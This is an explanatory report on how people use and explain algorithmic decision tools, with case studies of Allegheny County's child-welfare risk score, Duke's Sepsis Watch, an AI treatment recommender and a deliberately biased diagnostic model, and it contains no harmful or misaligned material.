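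Unlike the GDPR rule, which covers only decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The affected person can ask the organisation for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes those used to assess loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

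The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so its date appears unchanged. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it could be disputed whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

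These duties require more than most of the organisations in the 2020 interviews provided. A customer could learn from Organisation A's percentages which data the model had used, but they would give her little basis for challenging the decision. She would also need someone who could correct it, and the American branch managers could not do that even when they thought the system had missed something important. American law already required lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, yet the staff Lee and colleagues interviewed struggled to explain refusals to customers. A European lender could check its explanations by asking refused applicants what they understood and what they would dispute. None of the eight criteria in the 2020 examples would provide this information.

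## Child-welfare workers and a risk score

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make decisions themselves. Since August 2016 they have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide, but the tool does not explain the score.

### What the score predicts and what staff see

When someone reports a concern about a child, the county has to decide whether to investigate the family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges, for example, physical or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the score matters only for these reports. They made up 82% of all reports after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

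*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool, which had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The models used records of earlier reports, criminal history, public health services and welfare benefits. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, with a twentieth of cases at each score. Because the score is a rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is likely.

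Staff see only the highest score in the family. Suppose one child scores 1 for risk of another report and 15 for risk of foster care, while a sibling scores 10 and 3. The screen shows 15, but not which child or which prediction it came from.

A second version replaced the first in November 2018. It dropped welfare records and added birth records and broad categories of allegation. In a later document, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defined the target as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

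The call screener talks to the caller, searches the county's records, forms a recommendation and then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and decides whether to investigate. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label instead of the score. The supervisor can still decline to investigate, but has to document the reason.

### What workers did when the scores were wrong

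For the tool's first 17 months, a fault caused some database searches to return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores, compared them with those that workers had seen, and found that most of the errors were small. Their study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

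Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices. Of the families investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Below the highest scores, they were not clearly less likely to investigate a family whose score was too high.

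Workers could have produced these results without noticing an error. If they had ignored the score and judged each family from the county's records, their decisions would also have matched the corrected score better than the displayed one. But they did not ignore the score completely. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

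Some scores also differed because the records changed as a case went on, for instance when a different person became the alleged perpetrator. An investigation may add such information, which could make it look as if the tool had underestimated the risk for investigated families. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the fault.

In most laboratory studies of overreliance, participants had little information about a case beyond the model's inputs. Hotline workers could hear the caller and open the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but workers might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

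### Guessing what drives the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline in 2021. They report that most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The designers had withheld the details because they feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Yet anyone could look up the model's weighted variables in an appendix to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the method by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

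Workers found their own ways to learn how the tool behaved. Some made a game of guessing the score before running it. In their open office, they also discussed surprising scores, such as a 19 for a family in which nobody could see a serious problem. Some ran the tool twice, once with a particular relative and once without, to see how much that person's records affected the score. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs.

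These methods produced folk theories that were often right about which inputs mattered and less reliable about how. Kawakami and colleagues compared them with the published model:

| What workers believed | What the second version did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | It gave past reports a positive weight |
| Younger children score higher | It gave infants and toddlers more weight than teenagers |
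| Receiving welfare raises the score | It no longer used welfare records |
| More people in a report raise the score | More parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| The allegation makes little difference (some workers) | It used broad categories of allegation |

The fourth belief shows why trial and error can mislead workers. Adding a child to a report also brings in other records, and the screen shows only the family's highest score. A worker could therefore see the score rise after adding a child, even though the model gives a negative weight to the number of children.

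Workers used their theories to decide when to discount a score. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and screeners who recognised such "retaliation reports" from the calls did not take the resulting high score as a sign of danger. In another case, the score seemed high because of a father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also investigated one family despite its low score, because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whose presence the score did not reflect.

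The model has no input for any of this information. A SHAP chart might have helped by showing the screener that the father's records raised the score, but only the screener could know that those records were irrelevant.

### Pressure to agree

Workers sometimes went along with a score that conflicted with their own judgement. Managers and analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed a recommendation. During the observation, however, the same person switched from dismissing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but below the mandatory level.

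A study that counted only how often workers followed the tool would have recorded such agreement as trust. Workers could also comment on scores they thought were wrong, but they said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Some had stopped commenting.

Screeners also mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted events over two years. One pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement raises the risk that the model measures. Others found the longer view useful when they were undecided, but did not know how to combine it with their own judgement. A better explanation of how the model reached a score of 16 would not settle how much a possible removal next year should count in today's decision.

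Several workers nevertheless wanted explanations, such as the three inputs that had most influenced a score. They had particular trouble with scores between 10 and 14, which they generally disregarded. The study is small and covers one office, but it draws on observation as well as workers' accounts of themselves.

### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with the decisions the tool would have made alone. They assumed that, under the tool alone, every child in a family with a score of 15 or more, which the screen labels high risk, would have been investigated. In their original results, the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

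The county then supplied corrected data and different rules for excluding reports. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and these figures are the better ones to use:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
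| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The choice of 15 affects the size of the difference. In the corrected data, that rule would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while workers investigated about 47%, so the two are not equally strict. But the last row suggests that strictness does not explain the whole difference. Investigating only children with the mandatory label would have meant far fewer investigations than the workers carried out, yet the gap would still have been larger than the workers' gap.

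The table also shows that the disparity in the workers' decisions barely changed after the county adopted the tool. The workers reduced it only in comparison with an automated policy that the county did not use. Equal rates would also not prove that the decisions were fair, since Cheng and colleagues accept that a difference in children's needs could justify different rates.

In the original data, the tool alone seemed more accurate than the workers (51.0% compared with 46.5%), but in the corrected data it seemed less accurate (48.4% compared with 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called better. The accuracy measure is doubtful because the decision to investigate can affect the outcomes it uses. It counts an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months.

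The interviews suggest why workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. The team's own summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), describes a worker who disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier. Five screeners also considered whether racial bias had influenced a report. The researchers offer these only as likely reasons, because the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data.

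Other studies compare workers with and without a score, and find smaller racial disparities among those with one. The county's summary of a Stanford evaluation reports that the racial gap in investigations was 32% smaller after the tool was introduced, although the change was not statistically significant and the period included the pandemic. A study by Rittenhouse and co-authors, accepted for publication in May 2026, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, access to the score reduced the disparity among children with low scores. These findings can all be true if workers with a score treat Black and white families more equally than workers or the tool would alone.

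### Explanations designed with screeners

Allegheny's workers had to guess how their score worked, but a county in Colorado let researchers develop explanations for a similar one. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors for about a year. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the development of the Allegheny tool. The Colorado model was a regression that used 461 inputs to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Like Allegheny's, it gave scores from 1 to 20.

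The team first watched screeners at work. Groups spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life. When the team added the score to some past cases, screeners tended to ignore it if they disagreed with it, and one group said they did not understand its meaning well enough to use it.

The team then designed five displays and asked screeners about them. Later, 13 screeners each reviewed up to seven reports using four of the displays, completing 73 case reviews in total, and said which displays had helped.

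| Display | What it showed | Screeners' first reactions | Helpful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How much each input raised or lowered this child's score, calculated with SHAP | The most interesting | 91.8% of reviews |
| Factor distributions | What past children with a given score had in common, and how many left home | Too much for a live decision, but useful for training | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changed up to four inputs | Could be mistaken for advice, but useful to supervisors | 16.4% |
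| Factor importance | Which inputs mattered most to the model overall | Clear, but better for training | None |
| Similar cases | The histories of children with similar records | Could lead staff to judge one family by another | Not tested |

The sandbox result is surprising because Allegheny's workers had asked for a way to change inputs and had improvised one. They may have wanted to change inputs to learn how the tool worked, which is a different task from deciding about a family in a few minutes. The case details also had an advantage because that page opened first.

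### Changing the features

The case details confused screeners at first, although SHAP had calculated the scores as intended. The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child was under one, and SHAP gave each of these its own score. For example, if age in years contributed −0.1, "under one: true" contributed +0.5, and "between one and three: false" contributed +0.1, a screener would see a baby's age apparently both lowering and raising the risk. The revised display combines these scores into a single entry for age, which in this example would be +0.5. This leaves the total unchanged because SHAP scores are additive.

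The team made several other changes:

- "Features" became "factors", the word screeners already used.
- "Positive" and "negative" contributions became risk and protective factors, because a positive contribution to a risk score is bad news for a child.
- "Child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings".
- The page showed the ten largest contributions at first instead of more than 400, many of them close to zero.
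- Screeners could place risk and protective factors side by side, as they did in their own discussions.

Some inputs remain confusing even when they are reworded. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had considerably lowered a child's risk score, and could not imagine why that would protect anyone. The display accurately showed how the missing dates affected the score, but it didn't help the screener understand the family. Removing that entry would make the page easier to understand, but it would hide that gaps in the records affect the score.

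This experience changed the researchers' view of what makes a model readable. A regression is one of the simplest models, but this one was hard to follow because of its inputs. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that models are only as interpretable as their features. They classify the properties that features need for different users, and argue that developers should put as much work into translating data back into a form people understand as into preparing it for the model. An explanation method would then translate the data in a separate step, after calculating the scores.

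The test of Sibyl did not show that it improved decisions. The team paired real descriptions of reports with artificial input data, so there was no outcome to check, and some screeners noticed that the two did not match. Screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own view. Twelve data and social scientists who also tried the displays reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of the scientists deferred to the model completely because the case description made no sense to them. Tests on people without child-welfare experience could therefore exaggerate how much screeners would rely on a score.

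### Criticism, replies and the tool today

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised the Allegheny tool in *Automating Inequality*. According to Cheng and colleagues, Eubanks worried that the county might one day automate the decisions, and others have argued that the tool is biased against poor families. The county replied in January 2018 that Eubanks's account contained numerous inaccuracies, according to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Eubanks (2018) answered the county but praised its openness. The county has said that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. One supervisor noted that poorer families could still score higher because of other public records.

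In April 2022 the Associated Press reported concerns about reliability and racial disparities, drawing on the research by Cheng and colleagues. The county disputed several points, and researchers from the same university responded to what the county's page calls inaccuracies in the article. The ACLU of Florida describes a later analysis, which found that the tool could label households with disabled residents as higher risk, and that other design choices might have discriminated less without meaningfully changing accuracy. The group says it asked the county and the designers for comment and received none. Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reports that people complained to the civil rights division of the US Justice Department.

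Critics and workers both object that removing a child from home is a decision by the authorities and an imperfect measure of harm. The developers have addressed this with a 2020 study of hospital visits for injuries among children the model identified, since injuries are at least an outcome the agency does not decide. The Centre for Social Data Analytics lists the study on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

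The county was still using the tool in October 2026 and had advised other places that were considering one. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 document defines the target more exactly, as a court-ordered removal. A parent or a new screener who reads the current page could take a high score as a prediction that someone will hurt the child.

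### How people outside the agency see such scores

Families have even less information than the screeners. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that a lawyer who represents families told the Associated Press that many people do not know the tool exists. The county does not share the score beyond call screening, so even the caseworker who visits the family does not see it. Not everyone opposes such tools, though. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms.

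People may also judge a score by its source. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed online participants profiles of loan applicants with predictions of whether each would repay. Some participants believed a statistical model had made the predictions, and others believed a human analyst had. Within each group, some saw predictions biased against women and others saw unbiased ones. The applicants and their outcomes were otherwise identical.

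Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less interpretable than the analyst, even though both made the same predictions. The difference appeared after a single mistake and grew when the mistakes were biased. Participants rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model.

The participants in this experiment were judging loans to strangers, so they had less at stake than a parent facing an investigation. In Allegheny County, a person also makes the final decision, so a family might blame the supervisor, the score or both. But the experiment shows that a low interpretability rating does not necessarily mean an explanation was unclear, because participants gave the model lower ratings for predictions that were no harder to understand. To find out whether families understand a score, an agency would have to ask them what the score predicts and which records it uses.

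## Clinicians and sepsis warnings

The designers of Allegheny County's risk score chose to withhold its workings from staff. The developers of a sepsis warning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina could not reliably explain its individual scores, even to themselves, so they looked for other ways to earn clinicians' trust.

### Why hospitals use models for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection causes widespread inflammation and damages organs. More than 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and it is the leading cause of death in hospitals, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). Early treatment saves lives, but the early stages are hard to recognise. Doctors have not agreed on a single definition of sepsis, and experts reviewing the same patients often disagree about who has it.

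Treatment is also hard to complete on time. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, explain that American hospitals must report how well they follow a government protocol with dozens of steps in the six hours after detection. Patients at Duke often received the first treatments but not the later ones. A model can check every patient's record around the clock, and the software around it can remind staff which steps remain.

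Duke had already tried a simpler automatic warning. For some high-risk patients it produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day, and staff cancelled 86% of all notifications.

### Sepsis Watch

The hospital launched its new system, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department on 5 November 2018, as Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Every hour, a deep-learning model uses a patient's history, vital signs, test results and medicines to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. The result reaches the doctor in four steps:

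1. The software shows each patient as a coloured card on a tablet. Black means that the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis, and red means high risk.
2. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients across the hospital, monitors the cards.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor in charge of each patient with a black or red card.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the treatment until it is complete.

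A card turned red when the score passed 60%. At that threshold, the model's *positive predictive value*, the share of its warnings that are correct, was 20%, so anyone who took a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk.

Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its scores. The clinical leaders cared more about reducing false alarms than about interpreting the model. They also thought reasons would make little difference to treatment, because sepsis has many causes and the protocol is largely the same for all of them. Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a blood test. Most doctors don't know exactly how a laboratory produces a result, but they know how often the test is right and that regulators check it.

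### What nurses did when doctors asked why

Doctors asked the nurses for the reasons for the warnings. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the rapid response team, told WIRED, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm" (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). Sarro and other nurses began to read a patient's full record before calling doctors, a step the developers had not planned.

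Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse tells the doctor that a patient was flagged as high risk, mentions the cough that brought him in and the tests and antibiotics the doctor has already ordered, and asks whether the doctor is considering sepsis. These details show that the nurse has looked at the case. Nurses also grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

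On these calls, the nurses explained the patient's condition rather than the model. The cough may have had nothing to do with the red card, but the doctor could take it into account. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs a justification even though a model's output need not be explainable, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes considerable work. Like the pump maker's technicians, the nurses provided an explanation that the software had not.

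In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of how the hospital adopted the system, Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*. Sepsis Watch disrupted the usual hierarchy because nurses were now phoning senior doctors about a diagnosis, often without having met the doctor or seen the patient. The nurses had to be tactful enough to keep the doctors listening. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work.

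Without an official explanation, staff made up their own. One nurse believed that the system searched records for keywords, which it did not. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Another doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This theory was plausible, since the model's inputs included treatments and tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. It could also explain why some doctors found the calls unhelpful, because an alert prompted by a doctor's own suspicion tells the doctor little new. The developers changed their training and documentation after learning about such beliefs.

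### What gave clinicians confidence

The developers offered evidence about the system as a whole. They trained and tested the model on Duke's own patients, then ran it for three months without using it in patients' care, while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet for staff, based on a drug label, described the model's purpose and where not to use it, and noted that the model gave no reasons for its scores.

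The sheet also reported an *AUROC* of 0.88 on earlier patients and 0.94 on emergency visits in 2018. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when most patients don't have the condition, as the 20% figure shows.

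Other measures made the developers answerable for the results. They registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly to review problems and individual cases.

In the interviews by Sandhu and colleagues, nurses said they had come to trust the model by seeing it identify patients who turned out to have sepsis. The implementation team also sent them data on the programme's success. Doctors were less convinced. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and had received false alarms about patients with lung disease. Several asked to hear about cases that Sepsis Watch had caught and they had missed. Some also wanted to know how the model reached its predictions.

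Most of this evidence comes from people who helped build or run Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 interviewees had worked on its design. It is also unclear how much the model itself contributed. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, reports that hospital managers saw a dramatic improvement in care, but that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped simply by reminding doctors about sepsis. One doctor interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues described being more vigilant while waiting for the next call.

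### Treatment advice in intensive care

A doctor can later find out whether a patient flagged by Sepsis Watch had sepsis. Advice on treatment is harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used such advice, with and without explanations.

The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The team trained it on data from 18,143 patients at one medical centre. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, using the same k-means method as the map of research projects. For each group, it estimates which of 25 dose combinations (five levels of each treatment) leads to the best survival over time. It repeats this every four hours as the patient's condition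 changes.

Each clinician treated four real patients from past records while thinking aloud. The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in this one:

- no AI advice;
- a sentence stating the recommended doses;
- the same sentence with a SHAP chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's grouping;
- the sentence with a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

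For each treatment, clinicians then chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done in the past.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the sentence alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the explanations. Because clinicians saw the displays in a fixed order, some of the increase in ratings may also reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

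The recordings show how clinicians arrived at these choices. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice | Decisions it did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed or delayed others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Followed all of it when unsure, otherwise none | 6 of 9 |
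| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

The advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions, and clinicians changed their plan completely to match it in only 12. Yet about 30 decisions matched the AI's. Many of these clinicians must have been planning the same treatment anyway, so measuring reliance by agreement alone would overstate the AI's influence.

Negotiation is more common in treatment than in a yes-or-no diagnosis because treatment advice has several parts. One clinician agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once its general approach matched the clinician's own. These compromises may be sensible, but the model estimated the value of the whole combination, so its estimate does not apply when a clinician follows only part of the recommendation.

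The SHAP chart correctly showed why the model had put a patient in a certain group, but not why that group should get a certain treatment, so it could not resolve many disagreements. One clinician saw that a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, had influenced the grouping. The clinician could not see why this favoured fluids over vasopressors and rejected the advice.

Clinicians also had doubts that no chart would remove. Eight expected the AI to follow the standard guideline, which is to try fluids before vasopressors. One compared a recommended dose of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted to examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see how the body would respond to more fluid. Several said their overall trust would depend on rigorous evidence that the AI improved patients' outcomes, and no such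 evidence existed for the AI Clinician.

### A biased model that showed its evidence

Sivaraman and colleagues could not say which treatment was right, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues used cases with known diagnoses in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They deliberately biased a model and tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from that bias.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or more than one of these. For six patients, an AI also scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory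 Failure Diagnosis*, a standard model produced the scores for three of these patients, and a model biased on one of the diagnoses produced the scores for the other three. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also saw explanations, while 231 saw only the scores.

Without AI, clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American government site on patient safety. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, to about 77%, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

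The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting and recognised that bone density was irrelevant could have seen that the model was using a sign of age to diagnose a lung or heart problem. The clinician would then have had to discount the score. Participants in the apartment experiments likewise failed to use a visible formula to correct the model's errors, although a red notice about the strange layout helped them.

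The clinicians were answering a survey rather than treating patients, so they may have looked less carefully than they would at work. They also could not order another test. But they were professionally trained in this kind of diagnosis, so inexperience is less likely to explain the result.

### Validation or reasons

Some researchers think a hospital should base its trust in a model on tests with its own patients and a sound routine for acting on the results. Others think clinicians need to see the reasons for a prediction so that they can overrule it. American regulators lean towards the second view. The University of Michigan reports that Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it.

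Sepsis Watch is the main example for the first position because it entered routine care without explanations of individual scores. Experiments with doctors have also found little evidence that explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), health workers' acceptance of a tool depended more on its clinical performance and their initial attitudes than on the explanations.

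Explanations sometimes accompany better decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a gain in accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people catch incorrect advice.

The better argument for giving reasons with a warning is that validation describes an average. If one in five red cards is right, that figure does not help a doctor decide which one. Doctors at Duke could decide using the nurse's review of the record and their own examination. This worked because they had evidence that did not come from the model, and because the alert only prompted a second look. A clinician with less time or less access to the patient would depend more on the explanation of the score.

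Explanations can also help validate a model. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends using them across many cases to check whether a model relies too heavily on inputs such as age or race, and to find what its mistakes have in common. An evaluator who looked at a hundred X-rays from Jabbour's biased model might well have noticed the highlighted bones, even if a doctor with one patient did not.

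### Sepsis tools in use in 2025 and 2026

When clinicians trust a sepsis model because it has been validated, their trust is justified only if the validation was sound. Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records. An outside test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63, and the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found higher AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alarms and large differences between hospitals. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

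The result also depends on what the evaluators count. Most studies take the highest score that each patient received before sepsis began and ignore the rest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays both in this way and by counting every score separately:

| What counts as one result | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alarms for each correct one |
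|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient's highest score | 0.86 | 14.5% | About 6 |
| Every score | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

A nurse who watches the scores change during a shift sees performance closer to that in the second row. If a hospital told staff only about the 0.86, the figure would be true but would mislead them about what to expect. The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that a locally trained model's performance varied substantially across three common definitions.

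Sepsis Watch has performed well outside the hospital that built it. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes a test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) says the tool's performance across health systems is strong and that such results are uncommon. Duke has also extended a second version to another of its hospitals, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025).

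Accurate warnings help patients only if someone acts on them. Another system, TREWS, ran in five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. The study did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so those who responded quickly may have given better care in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that the main obstacle may now be fitting predictions into hospital work, including who receives an alert and how many they can handle. These findings favour the first position on sepsis warnings, but none comes from a comparison of a tool that gives reasons with the same tool without them.

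### Showing how uncertain a prediction is

A hospital can also tell staff how uncertain each prediction is. This is less informative than giving a reason, but it could show clinicians which predictions to check more closely. Earlier studies were encouraging. In a study of skin cancer screening, people better adjusted how much they relied on the model when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency, such as cases out of 100. In another study, 17 people estimating house prices thought more analytically and relied less on the model when shown its uncertainty.

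Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They tested such a display with 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital. Their software forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. One version showed the forecast only as a line. Another added a shaded band around the line to show the 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the actual value should fall 95% of the time. An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

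Participants had little trouble finding the days when they needed to change the staffing, scoring 0.94 with the band on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. They scored only 0.31 at finding the days with the least certain forecast of absences, and 0.38 at finding those with the most certain forecast of demand. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the band to 3.94 with it. Confidence was 4.44 with a third version, which also compared past forecasts with what had happened, but this was not significantly different from either of the others.

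Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but people who cannot tell which days are uncertain will also be less confident about days with a reliable forecast. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the difficulty was in reading the display, not in a faulty calculation. A frequency might be easier to read than a band, although this study did not compare the two.

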